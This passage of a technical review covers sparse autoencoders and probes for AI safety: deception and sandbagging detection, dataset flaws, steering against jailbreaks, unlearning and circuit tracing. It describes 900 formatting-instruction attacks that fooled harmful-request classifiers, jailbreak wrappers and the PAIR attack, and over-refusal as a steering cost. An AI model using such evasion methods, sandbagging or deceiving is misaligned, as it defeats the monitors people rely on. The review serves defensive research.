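### Choosing directions by their meaning

People can read what a latent responds to, so they can choose latents that ought to work in new situations. Most of the experiments above don't use this advantage, because they select latents automatically from the training data.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using principal components instead of SAE latents. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most, and computing them takes far less work than training an SAE. They trained their probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on three of Apollo Research's other deception datasets.

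An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then found the 8 most active and 8 least active examples for each of the top 100 components. A language model described how the two sets differed and rated how likely that difference was to apply in other situations. The researchers trained a new probe on only the 19 components with the highest rating, which raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging.

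For comparison, choosing components using labelled examples from the test datasets gave 0.929 and 0.832. Choosing them by meaning therefore achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already did too well for the comparison to be informative.

This supports the original argument for interpretable classifiers better than most of the SAE experiments do, though it covers only one model and one training set. It also shows that the method doesn't require an SAE. SAE latents might be easier to describe than principal components and so give better results, but Yoo and Skapars didn't compare the two.

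### Finding flaws in a dataset

In this area, SAEs have been most useful for finding flaws in the data used to train classifiers. In DeepMind's experiment, the question-mark latent mentioned earlier revealed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other differences in format before training their final probes. They doubt they would have noticed the flaw with linear probes alone, except by reading the prompts.

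The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe's AUROC of 0.999 came from a dataset that SAEs had helped to clean. Without the cleaning, the probe might have learned spurious cues. This kind of check doesn't require an SAE for the monitored model, because the flaws are in the dataset's text. A researcher can run the text through Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, correct the dataset, and then train a probe on a larger model.

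Anthropic's biology classifiers had a similar problem. One latent that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on academic formatting instructions, such as word limits and italics. Bricken and colleagues added each of three such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 attacks. Almost all of them fooled both the SAE probe and the ordinary one, although the team had found the weakness by reading SAE latents. When the team searched using only the ordinary probe's weights, it found phrases thanking the model for its help, which fooled the classifiers far less often.

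Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in two public datasets. In the first, which contains text by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that fired mainly on full stops distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. In the second, CoLA, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent seemed to fire on bad grammar. Many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were ungrammatical. The researchers estimated that 25% of the labels were wrong, based on a majority vote of three language models on 1,000 sentences.

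On the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the corrected labels more often than a 128-latent probe and much more often than logistic regression, probably because the two trained probes had learned some of the labelling errors along with the grammar.

The researchers then found both flaws without an SAE. For ChatGPT's full stops, they ran the ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it was most active on punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences where logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

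SAEs still have some advantages. Kantamneni and Engels found them considerably easier to use, because Neuronpedia already has examples and labels for each latent. They also think their simpler method could miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest cue, since an ordinary probe blends all its cues into one direction, while an SAE probe keeps them separate. Someone about to train a safety classifier could reasonably spend an hour looking at the top latents first, even if the final classifier is an ordinary probe.

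### DeepMind's decision to do less SAE research

Smith and colleagues announced with these results that their team would give less priority to fundamental SAE research. They called the findings disheartening but said that these alone did not justify the decision. Other groups had also reported that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them. The few cases where SAEs won a fair comparison mostly involved narrow or artificial tasks. Researchers had also found many flaws in SAEs, including absorption and missing concepts. The team argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they do better than other methods.

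The team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but it still expected them to help investigate puzzling behaviour and welcomed research on their fundamental limitations. It planned to study how models change in training, deliberately deceptive models, and models that reason at length.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, questioned what the experiments had tested. He argued that even SAEs that perfectly decomposed a model's activations might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers benefit from using only a few understandable concepts. He considered the negative answer valuable, but thought it counted against interpretability methods in general as much as against SAEs. He doesn't count linear probing as interpretability when researchers use the probe only as a classifier, without examining its direction.

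Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if they fail where a linear probe succeeds. He would have been satisfied with slightly worse performance from the SAEs, but he thought a clear gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts. He thought the practical conclusion was the same whether the cause was the SAEs or the concept itself.

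Nanda is right about detecting harmful requests. A developer with thousands of labelled examples should train a linear probe. Marks's argument matters more where such data can't exist. His example is a model that outputs what a person believes is correct instead of what the model represents as correct. If people can't tell the two apart, they can't label examples for a probe. An SAE might still have separate latents for them, and a researcher could then remove the one that represents the person's beliefs.

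Marks had helped to demonstrate this on a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers identified latents for gender by reading what activated them, then removed them without using any gender labels. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had therefore been easier than he thought, which made him less confident that the method would work on harder ones. He still thinks the argument holds when there are no telltale words to delete.

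Tom McGrath of Goodfire argued more broadly for unsupervised methods, which don't need labels, because he considers them the only way to learn something really new about a model. Nanda agreed that SAEs were still promising for finding the unexpected, but pointed out that the original hopes for them had been much more ambitious.

By December 2025, Nanda considered SAEs "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but worse than simple methods such as linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accordingly advises starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and probing, and trying more complex ones only if those fail.

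### Why the team still released Gemma Scope 2

The team published Gemma Scope 2 later the same month, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had given fundamental SAE research a lower priority. This is consistent with the release, because the team had decided to spend less time improving SAEs but still considered them a useful tool. Much of the value of a released suite also comes from other people, who can test uses that the team hasn't tried.

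Google DeepMind's *Announcing a new, open suite of tools for language model interpretability* (2025) presents the suite as a way to find out why a model has behaved unexpectedly. This purpose fits Nanda's distinction, because labelled examples are least likely to exist for such questions. Researchers can also study more complex behaviour in Gemma 3 models than in Gemma 2. The suite's finetuned chat SAEs correct one weakness of the original ones, but the harmful-intent results suggest that chat finetuning alone won't make a sparse probe as good as a linear one.

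## Changing behaviour by steering latents

A monitor can flag a harmful request, but it doesn't stop the model from answering. One way to do that is steering, for example by strengthening latents that lead the model to refuse. Steering also tests whether a latent has been interpreted correctly, since strengthening a latent that represents refusal should produce refusals.

### Adding and clamping

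Researchers steer with a latent in two main ways. They can add a multiple of its direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αd

Or they can clamp the latent, which means fixing its strength at a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − f)d

Here x is the activation, d is the latent's decoder direction, f is the latent's current strength, and α sets how far to push.

Suppose d has length 1. If the latent has strength 2 on a token and a researcher clamps it to 10, the activation moves by 8 along d. Adding the direction with α = 8 would do the same on this token. On a token where the latent already has strength 12, clamping to 10 moves the activation by −2 and weakens the latent, while adding still moves it by 8. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) uses addition to avoid such reversals. Clamping is better for switching a latent off, because clamping to 0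 changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive, while adding with α = −8 would move the activations on those tokens in the direction opposite to d.

### Adding the error back

Clamping a latent by encoding the activation x, raising the latent's strength by 8, and decoding the result gives x̂ + 8d, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x and d is the latent's unit-length decoder direction. The intended result is x + 8d, so this method also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. If x has length 100 and the squared error is 20% of its squared length, the error has length √2,000, or about 45, which is more than five times the length of the intended change.

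The remedy is to add the error, x − x̂, after decoding:

x′ = x̂ + (c − f)d + (x − x̂) = x + (c − f)d

The reconstruction cancels out, leaving only the intended change. Without this cancellation, a researcher can't tell whether a model behaves differently because of the latent or because of the SAE's errors.

The cancellation also means that steering by addition takes very little computation. If the amounts to add are fixed, a developer can combine any number of latents into one vector in advance and then run the model without the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, this cut the extra time per token from 0.9–2.2 milliseconds to less than 0.1 milliseconds. Clamping still requires computing the latent's current strength on every token.

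### Choosing the layer, strength and tokens

The best layer to steer depends on the behaviour. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Latents in the first half of each model mostly reflected the words in the input, while those in the last third mostly made particular words more likely in the output. This favours steering late layers to get a model to mention a topic. Researchers studying refusal and jailbreaks usually steer near the middle, probably because later layers are needed to turn a decision to refuse into words.

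Late layers can require much stronger steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searched for the strength at which each latent began to have an effect. At layer 20 of a 9B model, 2.7% of latents needed more than the highest strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36.

Researchers often set the steering strength as a multiple of the latent's highest observed activation. Too little strength has no effect, and too much makes the text stop making sense. One latent that Arad and colleagues tested made Gemma write about a girl whose "hair was a mess" at a suitable strength, but repeat the word "hair" over and over at a higher one. Since the right strength varies between latents, it is best to try several on one set of prompts and report results on another.

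Researchers have given less attention to which tokens to steer. Duan steered only the last token of each text, while others steer every token. The jailbreak study skipped the special tokens that structure a chat, because the SAEs had not learned to reconstruct them. This is sensible when clamping, because clamping relies on the encoder. When adding a fixed vector, those tokens may be worth testing too, since refusal latents are often most active there.

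### How SAE steering compared with prompting

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built the test that most later work on SAE steering responds to. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to make the chat model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

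score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't compensate for garbled text by mentioning the concept often.

The team tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and measured the score on five others.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Average over the four layers |
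|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.108 | 0.098 |

LoRA finetunes a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on text without the concept from the average on text with it. These methods and the probe used at most 144 examples per concept. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept.

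A latent that detects a concept well may be a poor way to produce it. On the benchmark's detection task, probes had an average AUROC of 0.940 and SAE latents 0.695, yet the probes' directions were worse for steering. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose a better latent for each concept, the latents' average AUROC rose to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

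Two features of *AxBench* probably made the SAEs look worse than they are. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, and when a label is wrong, the benchmark steers with a latent that doesn't represent the target concept. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the result. The task also suits prompting, since developers train chat models to follow instructions such as "mention baseball". Safety researchers often want to steer because a user is trying to override the model's instructions, a situation *AxBench* doesn't test.

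### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used many latents that couldn't steer anything. They proposed measuring each latent's effect before using it. First, they multiply the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into predictions, which gives the 20 tokens the latent should promote most. Then they raise the latent sharply while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,". For whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, they compute:

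P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the rise in P caused by steering. It takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data.

Few latents scored highly both for recognising words and for producing them. The "hair" latent had an output score of 0.81, although it did not fire on words about hair. Another latent fired reliably on the word "primary" but had an output score of 0.000005. Raising this latent did nothing useful at moderate strength, and at high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if it were completing "primary school".

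On the *AxBench* concepts for layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues obtained average steering scores of 0.546 and 0.470, respectively, by keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement on the published SAE results. But their unfiltered scores, 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, were already higher than the published ones. Filtering improved on these unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

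The filtered averages also leave out the concepts whose latents failed the test, while the other methods' averages cover all the concepts. Filtering helps a researcher choose which latents to try, but it doesn't help someone who needs to steer a particular concept whose only latent has a low score. Prompting still scored about 1.07 at both layers.

Better labels also improve steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using the tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. A latent got the label "baseball" if it fired often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They then clamped each latent at a strength chosen for that latent. For several forums, the average score was close to LoRA's but below prompting's. When they repeated the test with 100 random latents and Neuronpedia's labels, they got scores similar to those of Wu and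 colleagues, so the judge or the setup is unlikely to explain the improvement.

Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that the labels caused much of the original problem. However, their method favours easy cases because it keeps only common tags and the 50 best matches per forum. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for checking what latents mean than for use in products.

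Steering a concept may also take more than one latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, as one would expect if the SAE had split a concept among them.

### Whether interpretable latents steer better

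In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with clearer latents are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 3B. The SAEs had 16k latents and covered five types and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they measured the automated interpretation score and how well 100 of its latents steered on *AxBench*.

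Kendall's τ between the SAEs' rankings for interpretability and steering was 0.298, where 1 means that every pair of SAEs is in the same order in both rankings and −1 means that every pair is in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, and it disappeared among the densest.

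Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much raising each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, a measure similar to the output score. On Gemma 2 9B, the average steering score was 0.142 without selection, 0.255 with the output score and 0.289 with the new measure. Selecting latents this way did not improve steering more for the more interpretable SAEs (τ = −0.07).

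The team concludes that interpretability hardly matters for the latents that steer best. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the last comparison used each SAE's percentage improvement instead of its final score, and an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain. The first result is still a good reason not to choose a latent for steering just because its description is convincing.

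Sparsity doesn't reliably predict how well an SAE steers either. Jørgensen and Hansen found that very sparse SAEs steered about as well as denser ones. The jailbreak study tested 13 Gemma Scope SAEs at the same layer and found no consistent link between its results and either L0 or reconstruction error.

### Defending against jailbreaks

The strongest case for SAE steering in safety comes from that study, which chose latents by contrast and ignored their labels. The method, called CC-Delta, starts with a harmful request and the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. Many jailbreaks are wrappers that leave the request's wording intact, so the researchers could compare the same words in both settings. For each latent, they computed:

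difference = average strength on the plain request − average strength on the same words in the jailbreak

Suppose a latent's activation averages 5 on the plain request and 1 on the same words in the jailbreak. The difference is 4, so adding 4 times the latent's direction restores the activation the jailbreak suppressed.

The team discarded latents that changed in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflected the wrapper's format. It then used a statistical test, corrected for testing tens of thousands of latents at once, to keep only those that consistently rose or fell. It ranked the remaining latents by their median difference divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The developer chooses how many of the top latents to shift while the model runs, and by how much. Good results often required tens or hundreds of latents, which may be one reason earlier attempts with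 only a few did badly.

Searching by label would have missed most of these latents. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top latent had a label about freedom of speech and assembly, but others in the top five had labels about musicians and health-conscious drinks. All of the top 25 latents were weaker in the jailbreaks, and 19 never fired.

The researchers used 808 harmful requests and 12 jailbreaks. They selected latents using five wrappers and half of the requests, then tested on the other half with all 12 jailbreaks. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies on a 100-point scale. They also measured general knowledge with the multiple-choice exam MMLU, instruction-following with IFEval, and fluency with a language model as judge.

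The table gives the highest safety score each steering method reached without lowering any of the three other measures by more than 10 points. The dense vector is the average difference in ordinary activations between the same kinds of prompt, added at the same layer. The reminder is a prompt telling the model to be responsible, and the filter is OpenAI's moderation service applied to users' prompts.

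| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | Dense vector | Reminder | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta did better than the dense vector on all four models, though on Gemma 2 9B the difference was negligible. Its advantage was generally larger on jailbreaks the team had not used to select latents. On Llama, a simple reminder did better than either method. The filter did best everywhere, but this comparison omits its main drawback, which is that a real filter would sometimes block harmless prompts. The researchers assumed that a filter leaves the model's usefulness unchanged.

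Finetuning was also competitive. On Qwen, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are disturbed, reached a safety score of 79.5 and lowered no other measure by more than 4 points. But it used about twice as much training data as CC-Delta, and on the other three models it reduced instruction-following by more than 20 points. Unlike steering, its strength can't be adjusted after training.

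The team then tried PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request based on the target's replies. This lowered the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. With the same 10-point limit, CC-Delta raised them to between 25 and 36, while the filter raised them to between 36 and 39. With a 25-point limit, CC-Delta reached 63 to 68 on three of the models, well above the filter, but only 34 on Gemma 2 9B. A developer who can accept a much less capable model can therefore get protection that this filter doesn't provide. For most products, a filter would be the better first step, and a developer could add steering to it.

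### When steering stays local

Steering with a few latents is attractive because it should change one behaviour and leave the rest of the model alone. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, tested this by measuring how much behaviour changes for a given change in the activations. They expressed the change in activations as a fraction of the activation's length, so moving an activation of length 100 by 8 counts as 0.08.

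The researchers first switched off refusal latents in Gemma 2 9B to see how precisely those latents controlled refusal. For comparison, they removed an ordinary refusal direction, computed by subtracting average activations. Switching off the latents seemed more precise than removing the direction at every layer, because it affected 7 to 10 percentage points more replies for the same total change. But the SAE method concentrated its change in one layer, while the other method spread its change across the whole model. When the researchers removed the direction at the SAE's layer alone, switching off the latents affected 3 to 29 percentage points fewer replies than removing the direction did.

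The SAE also did much better than the all-layer method on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. Luo and colleagues didn't run the same-layer comparison on those models, so the advantage there could have the same cause.

The experiment that strengthened refusal in Gemma 2 9B is more relevant to a defender. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Relative change | Harmful replies, ordinary direction | Harmful replies, SAE latents | GSM8K, ordinary direction | GSM8K, SAE latents |
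|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.24 | 36% | 17% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.30 | 29% | 12% | 68% | 40% |
| 0.47 | 14% | 0.4% | 68% | 4% |

The SAE latents suppressed harmful replies more strongly than the ordinary direction for the same change, but they also sharply lowered GSM8K scores. Bringing harmful replies down to 30% lowered the score by about 3 points with the ordinary direction and about 19 with the SAE latents, so the ordinary direction is clearly the better choice here.

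Luo and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the jailbreak study, but the two methods differ. CC-Delta adjusts each latent by the amount a jailbreak typically changes it. Luo and colleagues raised the latents whose directions were closest to the refusal direction, and some of these could easily have other functions. Their SAE also had 16k latents, compared with 131k in the jailbreak study. On Gemma 2 9B, neither study found a meaningful advantage for SAEs over a dense vector when side effects were moderate. The best evidence for an advantage is CC-Delta's results on Llama and Qwen, which nobody has yet repeated with Luo and colleagues' mathematics test.

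### Predicting side effects

Knowing in advance which latents steer cleanly would save researchers a lot of testing. Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and measured two kinds of side effect. One was inconsistency, where steering the same latent shifts the model's predictions in different directions in different texts. The other was spillover, the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

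A simple approximation explains why spillover might be predictable. If g_j is the direction in which a later latent j is most sensitive to changes at the steered layer, then:

change in latent j ≈ α (g_j · d)

A direction that overlaps with many such sensitive directions should disturb many later latents. Duan therefore tried to predict side effects from properties that can be calculated without steering, including how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours, which latents fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output tokens.

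In all four models, the predictions were better than those based only on how often or how strongly a latent fires. Duan then used the predictions to sort new latents into cleaner and messier groups, and steered both on new text. In Llama, the latents predicted to be cleaner had 26% less spillover than the messier group but were no more consistent. In Gemma, they had only 4% less spillover and were, if anything, slightly less consistent.

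These groups had only 25 latents each, and the steering was very weak. Duan added each latent's direction with α = 1, while Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma 2 9B to strengths between 100 and 575. In GPT-2, the advantage in spillover had already faded when Duan doubled the strength. The method could help a Llama Scope user shorten a list of candidates, but it can't replace measuring side effects at the strength they plan to use.

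### Removing dangerous knowledge

Researchers have also tried steering for unlearning, which means suppressing what a model knows, such as facts useful for making biological weapons. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tested this on two small Gemma models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective, so the researchers clamped each one to a negative value whenever it fired. Clamping a single latent could make a model fail some of the questions with little effect on other subjects. Clamping many latents covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as bad as those of an existing finetuning method.

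Jørgensen and Hansen cite two further attempts to remove concepts with SAEs, both from 2025. But by March of that year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team already counted unlearning among the tasks where SAEs had done worse than simpler methods.

Even successful steering would not be unlearning in a strict sense, because the model's weights stay the same and the knowledge returns when someone runs the model without the intervention. A company that controls its own servers can prevent that. But anyone with a copy of an open-weight model such as Gemma or Llama can leave the steering out, so protection has to come from changes to the weights or to the training data.

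### Measuring the costs

A model can score high on safety by answering every question with nonsense. In the jailbreak study, CC-Delta's safest setting for Gemma 2 9B scored 98.9 out of 100 for safety but zero for fluency. A safety score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how much the steering degraded the model's output.

The most obvious drawback of strengthening refusal is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Researchers measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest has 250 of these, and OR-Bench has many thousands. The jailbreak study used about 16,000 OR-Bench prompts per setting and found that CC-Delta less readily caused over-refusal than it weakened models' ability to follow detailed instructions. Small increases still matter in a popular product, since one extra percentage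 point on a million harmless requests a day means 10,000 more wrongful refusals.

Simple tests can easily miss lost capability. When Luo and colleagues switched off 1,600 random latents in Gemma 2 9B, the model's MMLU score fell only from 69% to 68%, but its GSM8K score fell from 70% to 38%. An MMLU question takes a single step, choosing one of four answers, while a GSM8K mathematics problem takes many steps, each of which can go wrong. Tests should therefore include tasks with long answers. They should also cover instruction-following, which was usually the first ability to suffer in the jailbreak study.

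Garbled text can distort the safety score because some classifiers label it as harmful. Luo and colleagues counted a flagged reply as harmful only if it also passed an automatic check for length, variety of words and repetition. They then read 101 replies from Gemma 2 9B. In one setting, all 30 of the flagged replies that had failed the check were nonsense. In another, 25 of 30 flagged replies that had passed it were actually harmful.

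Even that check wasn't enough on Gemma 2 2B. With 1,600 refusal latents switched off, Llama Guard counted 48% of the replies as coherent and harmful, while the HarmBench classifier, which looks for actual compliance, counted fewer than 1%. On the larger models, the two classifiers mostly agreed. Defenders can make the opposite mistake, because a broken model can look as if it has learned to refuse. Checking for either mistake takes little work: using two classifiers and reading a few dozen replies at each steering strength.

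## Tracing a behaviour across layers

Steering can show that a latent makes a model refuse, but not what activated the latent. To find out, researchers trace the circuit behind the refusal, from the words of the prompt through each layer to the output.

### What SAEs for separate layers leave out

Suppose an SAE before an MLP has a latent for Polish surnames, and switching it off on one sentence weakens a latent in the SAE after the MLP. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that this doesn't show how the two latents are related on other inputs. English surnames might also activate the second latent, and Polish surnames might not activate it in other sentences.

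The difficulty is the MLP between the two SAEs. A latent's direction usually mixes a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. If z is the first latent's strength and z′ the second's, the estimated effect of one on the other is:

effect = z · ∂z′/∂z

Both factors depend on the text, because different neurons are active on different sentences. Any connection a researcher measures between the two latents therefore holds only for the text used to measure it.

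### Transcoders and skip transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE:

z(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, and training moves ŷ(x) towards the MLP's output instead of back towards x.

Each latent i now has an encoder direction e_i, which reads from the MLP's input, and a decoder direction d_i, which writes to its output. Its contribution to a latent j in a later layer, on the same token, is:

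contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i, the strength of latent i, depends on the text. If the dot product is 0.4 and z_i is 3, latent i adds 1.2 to latent j's pre-activation, ignoring the rescaling that most models apply before each MLP.

Researchers can do the same calculation with the model's input tokens, without any example text. For one latent in the first MLP of GPT-2 small, the tokens with the highest products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent fires on Polish and similar surnames. Transcoder latents are also about as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

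Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and an ordinary transcoder has to use latents to imitate it. A skip transcoder handles that part with a linear bypass:

ŷ(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

On a small model, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that adding a linear bypass, W_skip, to a transcoder improved its imitation of the MLP layer without lowering interpretability scores. But W_skip isn't sparse, so whatever passes through it has no latents to label, and the paper left interpreting W_skip for future work.

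It is less clear whether transcoders imitate an MLP's output better than SAEs reconstruct it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared them on a network whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse combinations of known vectors. Transcoders did better on every metric in every configuration, even though SAEs receive the MLP's output as input and transcoders have to predict it. On Gemma 2 2B, however, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than SAEs did, so the result may not hold for ordinary language models.

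### Latents that span several layers

A concept can stay in the residual stream for many layers. Separate transcoders may then each learn a latent for it, so the circuit contains many near-copies of the same latent. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can instead use a single latent that reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers together, whereas a cross-layer transcoder imitates their MLPs. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 are "weakly causal", meaning each latent reads from one layer and can reconstruct only that layer and later ones. Other crosscoders compare two models.

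Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) published *circuit-tracer*, a free library for tracing circuits, and trained several transcoders and CLTs to use with it. The table lists the main releases for Gemma and Llama.

| Type | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Gemma 2 2B (Gemma Scope); all five sizes of Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | 3.1 8B (Llama Scope); 3.2 1B (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Skip transcoder | All five sizes of Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | – |
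| CLT | Gemma 3 270M and 1B (Gemma Scope 2); Gemma 2 2B (Hanna and colleagues) | 3.2 1B (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Crosscoder | Four layers of each size of Gemma 3 (Gemma Scope 2) | – |

CLTs need a lot of memory and computation because every layer has a separate decoder for itself and for each later layer. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoders, which is 351 for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B and 1,953 for the 62 layers of the 27B model. The number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. In a naive implementation the computation does too, but McDougall and colleagues kept its growth roughly linear with software that takes advantage of most latents being inactive. They still had to split the weights across many chips, which is probably why the suite has CLTs for only the two smallest models.

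To save training time, the team built its multi-layer models from single-layer SAEs and transcoders it had already trained. Matryoshka training had put the broadest latents first, so the team could take the first few thousand from each layer. This produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often had latents for the same concept.

The team's solution was to start at the earliest layer and, for each latent it chose, exclude the most similar latent in each later layer. It measured similarity as the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. If it chose a latent for Texas at layer 5, for example, it would exclude the closest match at layer 6, at layer 7 and so on. The paper mentions no minimum similarity, so the method may also exclude some latents that are the closest match in their layer but not very similar.

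Combining latents from many layers makes L0 too high at first, so the team began training with a high L0 target and lowered it over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their initial values after training, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram showing which latents contributed to one prediction and how they affected each other. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the current method, developed at Anthropic using cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method also works with ordinary transcoders. A standard example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which Gemma 2 2B completes with "Austin".

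The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and record which latents are active. The replacement model is too inaccurate to use alone. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, though these excluded the easiest predictions. The researcher therefore adds back the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoders' approximation of it, as a separate "error node". With the error nodes included, the output on this prompt exactly matches the original model's.

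Next, the researcher holds attention fixed. An attention pattern determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and it normally changes with the activations. Treating the recorded patterns and rescaling factors as constants leaves only linear steps between one latent's output and another's pre-activation.

The effect of a source s on a target t is then:

A = a_s × w

The source's strength is a_s, and w adds up all the linear routes from s to t, including routes through attention to other tokens. One backward pass from t gives its incoming effects from every source. Here is an invented example for a latent that promotes the word "Austin":

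| Source | Strength | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for Texas | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Latent for capital cities | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| The token "Dallas" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Error node | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

Apart from any constant, the effects add up to the target's pre-activation, so 60% of it comes from the Texas latent. Repeating the calculation for each latent produces the graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that building a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential latents takes seconds for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

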